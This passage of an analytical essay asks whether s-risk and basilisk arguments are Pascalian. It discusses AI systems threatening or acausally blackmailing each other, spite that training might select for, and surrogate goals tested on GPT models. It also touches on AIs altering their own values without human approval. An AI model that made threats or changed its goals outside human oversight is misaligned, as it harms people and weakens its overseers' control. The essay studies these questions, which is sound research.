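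Counting the routes to a scenario and the links in each route is therefore a weaker guide to its likelihood than it seems. It is more useful to ask what all versions of the scenario have in common and how likely that is. S-risk scenarios all involve a future with vast numbers of beings who can suffer, while basilisk scenarios all involve an AI that gains something by punishing people for what they did before it existed. The first seems far more likely, although this judgment isn't based on any measurement.

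### Acausal does not mean Pascalian

The basilisk's strangest feature is that its threat has to work through prediction, with no signal from the threatener to the target. This feature does not reliably separate basilisk scenarios from suffering risks with ordinary causes, because there are counterexamples on both sides.

The standard example of a Pascalian argument involves nothing acausal. Bostrom's mugger says that he will use magic to give Pascal extra happy days. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a case without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable within two years. He says that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines, but is £2 short on its electricity bill. He has forgotten his wallet, so humanity's survival may depend on someone buying him a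 pint of that ale.

This mugger does surprisingly well on some of the criteria. Diseases, vaccines and unpaid bills are all familiar, and he takes the stake from research on how many people might live in the future. But he has made up the connection between the pint and the vaccine. His advice is also unstable, since spending £2 on something else might be equally decisive. Familiar mechanisms at every step are therefore not enough without a reason to believe that the steps connect.

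Suppose a player faces a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy who makes the same choice as she does 99 per cent of the time. If she follows evidential decision theory, she expects $990,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting, the same sums as in Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory she should defect, and that may be right. But her argument for cooperating doesn't involve a tiny probability or an enormous stake. Even if she thought evidential reasoning had only a 10 per cent chance of being correct, she could weigh an expected gain of about $98,000 from cooperating against an expected loss of $900.

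Caspar Oesterheld extended this reasoning in 2017 to what he and others call *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains many agents who reason much as we do, nearly all too far away to contact. If someone here decides to give some weight to those agents' values, that is evidence that many of them are making a similar decision, and therefore that some are giving weight to hers. This kind of cooperation involves no threats and, unlike acausal trade, doesn't require anyone to simulate anyone else or make one favour conditional on another.

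Whether this reasoning is Pascalian depends partly on why someone accepts it. Its two assumptions, a very large universe and a decision theory that counts acausal influence, both have serious defenders. A small influence on each distant agent isn't a problem in itself. Oesterheld compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. No particular ball is likely to be blue, but the box almost certainly contains about a thousand blue ones. The comparison fails if the influences are correlated, so that a person probably affects nobody but has a tiny chance of affecting everyone. Someone who is practically certain of causal decision theory, but cooperates anyway because her influence would be enormous if she were wrong, is in much the same position as the victim of Pascal's mugging. Defenders of the idea accept this and answer that nobody should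 be so certain of causal decision theory.

Working out which acts acausal reasoning favours is a harder problem, because nobody knows what distant agents value or which of our acts would count as cooperating with them. Suppose someone gives acausal influence a 10 per cent chance of being real and thinks that, if it is, the value of some act lies anywhere between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. The act's ordinary effects are worth 10²⁰, which is trivial by comparison, so overall it is worth somewhere between −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. She can't tell whether the act is good or bad, even though 10 per cent is not a tiny probability. Defenders reply that many kinds of agents would welcome a general commitment to benefit others, and that ordinary attempts to improve the far future are also hard to predict. That seems a fair defence of modest conclusions, such as favouring compromise between different values, but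 a much weaker defence of multiplying an act's value by the number of agents in the universe.

### Seven scenarios compared

| Scenario | Precedent for the mechanism | Evidence can shift the probability | Stake not set by the claimant | Stable direction | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming on a larger scale | yes | yes | partly | mostly | several |
| A cruel ruler with advanced technology | yes | yes | partly | mostly | several |
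| Digital minds as forced labour | partly (slavery) | yes, but slowly | partly | partly | several |
| Conflict between AI systems | partly (human wars) | yes | partly | partly | several |
| Evidential cooperation with distant agents | no | a little | mostly | partly | a short chain |
| A mugger who claims magical powers | no | yes, if he demonstrates them | no | no | one chain |
| A basilisk | no | hardly | no | no | variants of one long chain |

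The entries are rough judgements, and people could reasonably change several of them. In the first four rows, the stake is only partly independent of the claimant. Resources limit how much suffering is possible, but whoever describes the scenario still decides how much of those resources is used to cause suffering. The mugger does better than the basilisk in one respect, because Pascal meets him in person and can ask for proof.

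The scenarios at the top of the table differ from those at the bottom on nearly every criterion, but the ones in the middle differ only gradually from each other. No particular number of favourable entries makes a scenario worth taking seriously. A person can consistently worry about cruel rulers while finding forced digital labour too speculative to act on, or take forced digital labour seriously without having to accept the basilisk.

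### Precedent for the mechanism, but not the scale

The first column overstates the precedent for s-risks. By Baumann's definition, no s-risk has ever occurred, so every precedent is for something much smaller. Factory farms kill tens of billions of land animals a year, but a thousand times as many would not fit on Earth. Suffering on a cosmic scale would require widespread space settlement or conscious digital minds, neither of which has a precedent. DiGiovanni describes the claim that digital minds could suffer as philosophically controversial.

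A familiar mechanism may also stop causing suffering before it reaches that scale. If cultivated meat becomes cheaper than farmed meat, people who care about costs and not about animals would abandon factory farming for the same reasons they adopted it. DiGiovanni mentions this possibility, along with the arguments that people could design digital minds to be happy and that future people may be willing and able to end familiar kinds of suffering. Citing factory farming as a precedent for suffering in space assumes that cruel methods of production will still cost less than humane ones there.

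Daniel answers that neither technology was invented for the sake of the argument. He says that machines could in principle be sentient on most of the views philosophers of mind now hold, and that people have other reasons to expect superintelligent AI, which would make space settlement much easier. The philosopher Petra Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to treat space settlement and digital minds as negligible possibilities, according to a forum post summarising her working paper on tiny probabilities and the far future. People have also been careless about suffering outside meat production. DiGiovanni compares future digital labourers to enslaved people, whose owners caused suffering mostly because they gave their victims' interests no weight.

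This answers the charge that s-risks are pure invention, but it doesn't make them likely. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to vast numbers of conscious beings existing in space or on computers, then 10 per cent to their owners not caring about them, and then 10 per cent to the cheapest way of using them involving suffering. The combined probability is one in a thousand. These numbers are no better supported than the ones for the basilisk, and someone more pessimistic about human nature could easily get 10 per cent. But a person would have to be extraordinarily confident about technology or morality to get a probability anywhere near as low as those Pascal gave his mugger. The objection does undermine the habit of moving straight from "factory farming happened" to "astronomical suffering is likely" without asking about the scale.

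### What one donor can change

A risk can be fairly likely and still be Pascalian for the person deciding what to do about it. Suppose an s-risk has a probability of 1 per cent, and a billion dollars of well-chosen work would lower that to 0.99 per cent, a drop of one in 10,000. A donor who gives $10,000 provides a hundred-thousandth of that money. If her share of the effect is proportional, the chance that her gift changes whether the outcome occurs, called her difference-making probability, is one in a billion.

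Kosonen's estimates of how much $10,000 would lower the risk of extinction over the coming century are even smaller, according to the forum summary of her paper.

| Use of $10,000 | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion less risk of extinction |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion less risk of extinction |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion less risk of extinction |
| Malaria prevention | about 2.5 lives saved |

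If the AI exists and punishes people who refuse it, the target's obedience decides whether it punishes her. Her chance of making a difference is therefore almost as high as the chance that the story is true. On the invented figures above, that is one in ten million, a hundred times the donor's chance, so someone who compared only these two probabilities would worry about the basilisk first.

People often defend the donor by pointing out that everyone acts on tiny probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates a voter's chance of deciding an election with n voters at k/n, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. With 30 million voters, that is between one in 30 million and one in 3 million. But the result also affects about n people. If the better party would make each of them $100 better off, a vote is worth between $100 and $1,000 to the country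 as a whole, however large n is. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and crashes caused by engine failure are much rarer still, but nobody thinks that a pilot who trains for engine failure has fallen for Pascal's mugging. Kokotajlo (2018) writes that long-termist projects "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors", because most principles that condemn them would also condemn voting and fastening a seatbelt. He also thinks it would be naive to put a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction before everything else.

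Voting is a good reply to the claim that a one-in-a-billion chance is always too small to matter, but it doesn't show that the donor's estimate is reliable. Elections are frequent, we know exactly how a vote affects the result, and a voter usually knows which party she prefers. The donor multiplied three guesses together, and she may not be sure that the project she supports won't backfire. That doubt weakens her reason to donate, just as a voter would have less reason to vote if she didn't know whether her vote would go to her own party or its rival.

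Another difficulty with cut-offs is that they depend on how we describe a choice. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging points out that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Crossing a road once without looking is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but doing it every day for a lifetime is a bad idea. The donor could likewise consider one gift, a lifetime of gifts or the efforts of everyone who shares her aims.

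Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities should ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference. She imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth, and many defence systems that each have a tiny chance of stopping it, at a small cost. If every operator ignores tiny probabilities, nobody launches and the asteroid hits, although launching all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. A commenter on the summary objected that a consequentialist has no obvious reason to consider the group's probability, since the donor can't choose what the group does. The commenter allowed that evidential decision theory could supply a reason, because her decision is evidence about what similar people will decide, but doubted that this would matter much without counting similar agents throughout a very large universe. If the commenter is right,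 acausal reasoning can make a choice less Pascalian.

Even if the commenter is right that the group's chance of success gives the donor no reason to act, it helps explain why her own chance is so small. Her chance is small mostly because her contribution is small, whereas the chance of being punished by the basilisk is small mostly because the story is doubtful. If 100,000 donors each give $10,000, they will raise the billion dollars and together have a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing the s-risk. If 100,000 people obey the basilisk, the chance that it would have punished any of them is still about one in ten million.

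## Are threats between future AI systems Pascalian too?

No one has seen two powerful AI systems threaten each other with atrocities, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely such threats are. But threats have long been part of politics, and most involve only a demand and a known way of hurting someone. A threat between AIs that can communicate would be of this ordinary kind. If they can't communicate, and each has to infer what the other would do, the threat would be acausal blackmail, like the basilisk. Unlike a human, though, an AI target might be able to model the blackmailer well enough for the threat to work.

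### Threats that somebody delivers

Suppose one AI cares about the welfare of every conscious mind, and another cares only about controlling as much territory as it can. The second threatens to create and torment a vast number of digital minds unless the first hands over half its resources. If the first refuses and the second carries out the threat, the result could be an s-risk that neither wanted.

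DiGiovanni grants that such AIs would have a reason to avoid this outcome, since it is worse for all of them. But rational people still fight wars, even though wars are usually worse for both sides than a settlement, so he expects the familiar causes of war to apply to AIs too. The ability to make binding commitments might add to the danger. DiGiovanni's research agenda, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each learns what the other has done only after a delay, when the demands already add up to 120 per cent and neither successor can back down. Each AI could have promised to lower its demand in that case, but it might have feared that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

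Even if each AI were loyal to its developers, AIs serving rival governments could still fight. DiGiovanni also worries that developers who train their systems separately may give them incompatible ideas of fair bargaining. If one AI considers equal shares fair and another thinks shares should reflect each side's contribution, both could reject a settlement that either set of developers would have accepted.

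Jesse Clifton, who led the Center until January 2025, set out a research agenda on these problems in December 2019. According to LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, its sections cover governance, credibility, peaceful ways of bargaining, current AI designs and the foundations of rational agency. Researchers have since also studied spite. DiGiovanni cites work in evolutionary game theory suggesting that training might select for AIs that want to harm others, either unconditionally or in retaliation.

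Training that rewarded AIs for what they won in negotiations could favour vindictive ones, even if nobody intended it to. In the earlier example, Alice had to spend $500 to ruin Bob, so he could doubt that she would do it once he had refused to pay. If she enjoyed ruining people who refused her, and valued that enjoyment at more than $500, he would have no reason to doubt it. Unconditional spite would be less useful for extortion, because Bob has no reason to pay somebody who will ruin him anyway. Training might still favour it if AIs were ranked against each other, because harming a rival would then be as good as helping oneself.

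Most objections to the basilisk do not apply to threats between future AI systems. The threatener can state its demand, so the target needn't guess what would count as obedience. The threatener can also gain by punishing a refusal if other AIs are watching.

There is a good argument that threatening simulated beings makes little sense when the target is human. A president who heard that 10⁵⁰ simulated beings would suffer unless he changed a policy would probably ignore the threat, but he would take a threat to identifiable voters seriously. Someone willing to torture simulated minds would presumably also be willing to threaten the target's family or career, and those threats are easier to make and more persuasive. The argument is weaker when the target is an AI that has no family and cares about digital minds as much as about anyone else, and when the threatener already owns the computers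 needed to run the simulations.

So the mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it will operate on a cosmic scale. It requires several AIs of roughly comparable power, since a single AI that had defeated every rival would have nobody left to threaten. At least one must care about suffering, and another must be willing to exploit that. Threats between humans sometimes end in violence, but we can't infer from this how often superintelligent negotiators would make the same mistakes. We can expect to learn more as AI systems begin to negotiate with each other.

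### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal given to an AI so that threats will be aimed at something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain it with a business dispute in which Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him.

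1. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market. She could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business.
2. Before she does, Bob makes his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements.
3. Alice finds out. Threatening to burn $100 is now just as likely to work, and would cost her the same to carry out, so she can make that threat instead.
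4. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have done before. If it refuses, Alice burns her money and his business is unharmed.

Suppose the advertisements would have cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales, his agent refuses half of all such threats, and Alice always carries out the threats it refuses. Before the change, each threat cost him $500 on average, besides the risk of having to leave the market. Now he faces only the risk of having to leave the market. Alice is no worse off, which distinguishes a surrogate goal from a refusal policy.

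She is also no better off, so she might as well go on threatening to run the advertisements. The Center's agenda suggests giving her a small incentive to switch. For example, Bob's agent could respond to a threat to burn $99 exactly as it would to a threat of $100 in advertising. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the alternative of making the agent less willing to give in to threats against Bob's business, but this could harm him if Alice is too incompetent to notice the surrogate goal.

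In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who is afraid of death threats and makes herself care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter. Such spheres hardly ever occur naturally, so her new goal won't interfere with the rest of her life. He doubts that people can change their goals like this, though he suggests in a footnote that some people's strong reactions to the burning of a flag or a holy book might be similar.

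The surrogate goal is surprisingly hard to implement. Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares about burned money, but an agent that does care has a reason to hide it from her. The surrogate also has to be about as easy to threaten as the original goal. If it is easier, Bob has made extortion more profitable. If it is harder, threateners lose income and may want to attack his actual business to punish him for adopting the surrogate. Matching the two is even harder because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

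Surrogate goals raise further complications when many agents adopt them. If every member of a family chooses a different one, a criminal may go back to threatening the relative they all love, because that puts pressure on everyone at once.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and objected that the surrogate goal would not be stable. An AI that cared about platinum spheres would want to protect them from threats too, perhaps by adopting a second surrogate or deleting the first. Baumann answers that the AI could also care about keeping its new goals. He adds that an AI following updateless decision theory could adopt a policy of taking threats against the spheres seriously, without changing its goals. That seems a reasonable reply, although he admits that nobody yet knows how best to make such a commitment.

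Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build surrogate goals into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and sampled 20 responses to each. They wanted a model to give in to both threats equally often. Training the model on examples worked much better than simply telling it to adopt the surrogate goal. So did having it detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation that never mentioned surrogate goals. This last method had the fewest side effects.

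The models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are weak by current standards. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The experiment suggests that Bob could give his agent the right behaviour, but it didn't test whether Alice would believe in that behaviour and change her threat.

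### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they don't need to agree on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must dare or swerve. They might agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. In the version below, the coin toss would be worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 to each driver. But a driver who is sure the other will swerve expects 5 from daring, so she will reject the coin toss, and both drivers may be this confident.

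A safe Pareto improvement replaces the game with one where the drivers choose between two tokens, marked "dare" and "swerve". They commit beforehand to carry out whatever result the tokens produce.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

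The new payoffs are possible because the second driver can also concede, which gives her nothing and the first driver 8. She would never concede without an agreement, because swerving always gives her more. But the drivers can agree that she will concede and the first driver will then pay her 3, 4 or 5, depending on the tokens. These agreements produce the last three rows. If both tokens are "dare", the drivers hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real collision and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which is worth −2 to each.

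Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Against a driver who dares, swerving is still better (3 rather than −2), and against one who swerves, daring is still better (5 rather than 4). So if the drivers choose their tokens as they would have chosen their real moves, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to settle who is bolder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this condition as an explicit assumption, that people play games with the same structure in the same way. The assumption is plausible for a computer program that responds only to payoffs, but a person might well dare more often once the crash was less deadly.

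The Center's agenda applies the same principle to conflict between AIs. In one example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of their successor. The first insists on a 50 per cent share, while the second demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Their demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Each could instead adopt a program that makes the same demand but adds a fallback. If the negotiation fails and the other side has also adopted such a program, both will try to seize power without a doomsday device. Both prefer this to the original result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this *renegotiation*. In another version, the AIs accept the result of a simulated war instead of waging a real one.

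An AI may still refuse such an arrangement because its rival might demand more once failure is less harmful, much as insured people may take more risks. The Center proposes that an AI participate only if the other side would have made the same demands without the arrangement, but this is hard to verify. The AIs might also prefer different safe improvements and be unable to agree on one, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

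By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk's conceptual research focused on getting AIs to use safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. Its empirical work is on how undesirable personas emerge in language models. According to the 2026 agenda, advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but the Center wants to prevent people or early AIs from ruling them out by accident. For instance, developers might adopt a sensible-sounding rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

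That concession makes the work less likely to matter. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic conflict that a safe improvement could prevent, and a 90 per cent chance that AIs would find the improvement themselves. Then the Center can influence only a tenth of a percentage point, and its researchers would probably remove a small part of that at best. But these probabilities are far higher than those in Pascal's mugging, and a slight change in the numbers wouldn't reverse the aim of making failed negotiations less destructive. A particular project might backfire, for example by making AIs slow to commit to something useful. Work on causal threats is speculative, but it doesn't seem to be Pascalian unless someone defends it by positing a larger war whenever a critic lowers the probability.

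### When the AIs never meet

Acausal blackmail fails against people mainly because we can't distinguish a real threat from a bluff, so an AI gains nothing by making the threat real. An AI that could prove how a distant AI would behave might be able to tell the difference. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* raised this problem and worries about what happens once advanced AI exists, even if it is aligned with human values. They think fully understanding the danger would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from a superintelligence.

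Some people who discuss s-risks online rank acausal blackmail above every other danger. In their scenario, an AI in another universe blackmails our AI into torturing everyone. One reply was that this sounds like lunacy. Another was that ordinary conflict has happened countless times in history and deserves more attention.

In his 2014 explanation of why the basilisk fails, Yudkowsky allowed that two AIs with enough knowledge of each other might cooperate with confidence in a prisoner's dilemma. It is less clear that they would blackmail each other, because trading partners both want to understand each other, while a target is better off never learning about the threat. But an AI might study distant civilisations to trade with them and discover a blackmailer among them. It could try to look only for trading partners, but it may not be able to tell whether it has found a partner or a blackmailer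 until it has studied it.

Greater intelligence also helps the target. A policy of refusing threats works better against a blackmailer that makes few mistakes, and two AIs that can prove things about each other should make fewer. They could still end up in a commitment race, and nobody has shown who would win. So the old reason for dismissing acausal blackmail fails here, but that doesn't mean the blackmail would work.

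### Acausal normalcy

Critch, whom Raemon quotes at length in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, offers a more reassuring picture he calls *acausal normalcy*. It starts from his view that distant civilisations would rely on proofs about each other instead of simulations. Simulation takes computing power, and simulating someone who is simulating you means also simulating yourself, and so on without end. A proof can avoid this regress.

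One such proof uses Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that both sides cooperate. Each side follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that x would be true if it were provable". Suppose x is provable. Then it is also provable that x would be true if it were provable, so by the rule both sides cooperate, and x is true. This argument proves that x would be true if it were provable, which is what each side needed to prove, so both cooperate. Neither side has simulated anything, but each has to know that the other follows the rule.

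Critch argues that one-to-one deals are inefficient. A civilisation would do better to work out what distant agents generally value and provide that, because many of them could then reward it for the same act. He adds that these agents would form something like a society, with norms as well as trades, and that members could refuse to deal with anyone who broke the norms. On this view, a blackmailer would face other agents besides its victim. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have laws and relationships among themselves.

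Critch argues that proofs can take less computation than simulations and that serving many partners at once is more efficient than serving one. He mostly assumes what his account also requires: a large number of agents who can reason about each other, whose values overlap enough for a stranger to guess them, and who would enforce their norms against an extortionist. He suggests that respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home without consent, is probably a widely shared norm, but he leaves the full argument for later. He also strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms. An agent far more powerful than the others might have little use for them.

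The efficiency of proofs doesn't favour kindness over blackmail either. In the lemma, x could equally be the statement that the target pays and the threatener leaves it alone. A target has an obvious reason not to adopt a rule that leads it to pay, but that is an argument for refusing blackmail and doesn't follow from the mathematics. The commenter who had been anxious about acausal extortion for ten months noticed this too, and found proofs "a bit more scary" than simulations.

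Acausal blackmail between AIs has a much weaker basis than causal threats do. There is a mathematical mechanism for agreement at a distance, but no evidence that any distant AI exists, let alone that it would use the mechanism for extortion. We could learn something about the target by observing how AIs reason about decision theory, but little about the blackmailer.

The basilisk argument implies that people should obey, but that advice reverses if a rival AI punishes obedience. Concern about threats between future AI systems is better in this respect, because it implies that people should build systems that can handle threats sensibly, which is good advice whatever the blackmailer wants. Unfortunately, nobody knows how to handle acausal threats sensibly. An AI might do best to refuse them all, to adopt a surrogate goal, or to avoid thinking about blackmailers until it understands the subject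 better. A modest amount of research on that question seems defensible, but putting it ahead of everything else because there might be 10⁵⁰ universes full of victims would be Pascalian.

### Should researchers publish work on threats?

Some people who care about s-risks would prefer not to discuss this publicly, in case it gives a future AI the idea of threatening astronomical suffering. Defenders of openness reply that a superintelligence will think of such threats anyway, since drug cartels and dictators already threaten what their victims love most, and religions have warned of eternal torment for thousands of years. These defenders also argue that a small, closed group is unlikely to solve such a complicated problem, so getting more people to work on it is worth some risk.

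Yudkowsky worries that explaining the flaw in a dangerous idea may help somebody repair it, which is a reason against discussing such ideas publicly. This worry is more persuasive for details than for the general idea. A superintelligence could work out the details itself, but a malicious person or a less capable AI might not be able to, and a published method for making threats of mass suffering credible could help them.

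Some safeguards, by contrast, work only if threateners know about them. Alice can't threaten to burn her money instead of attacking Bob's business unless she has heard that his agent cares whether she burns it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda suggests that AI companies include good material on safe Pareto improvements in their training data. For now, though, the Center plans to keep its benchmark of AI research ability in this field private, partly because training on it might also make companies' models better at general abstract reasoning.
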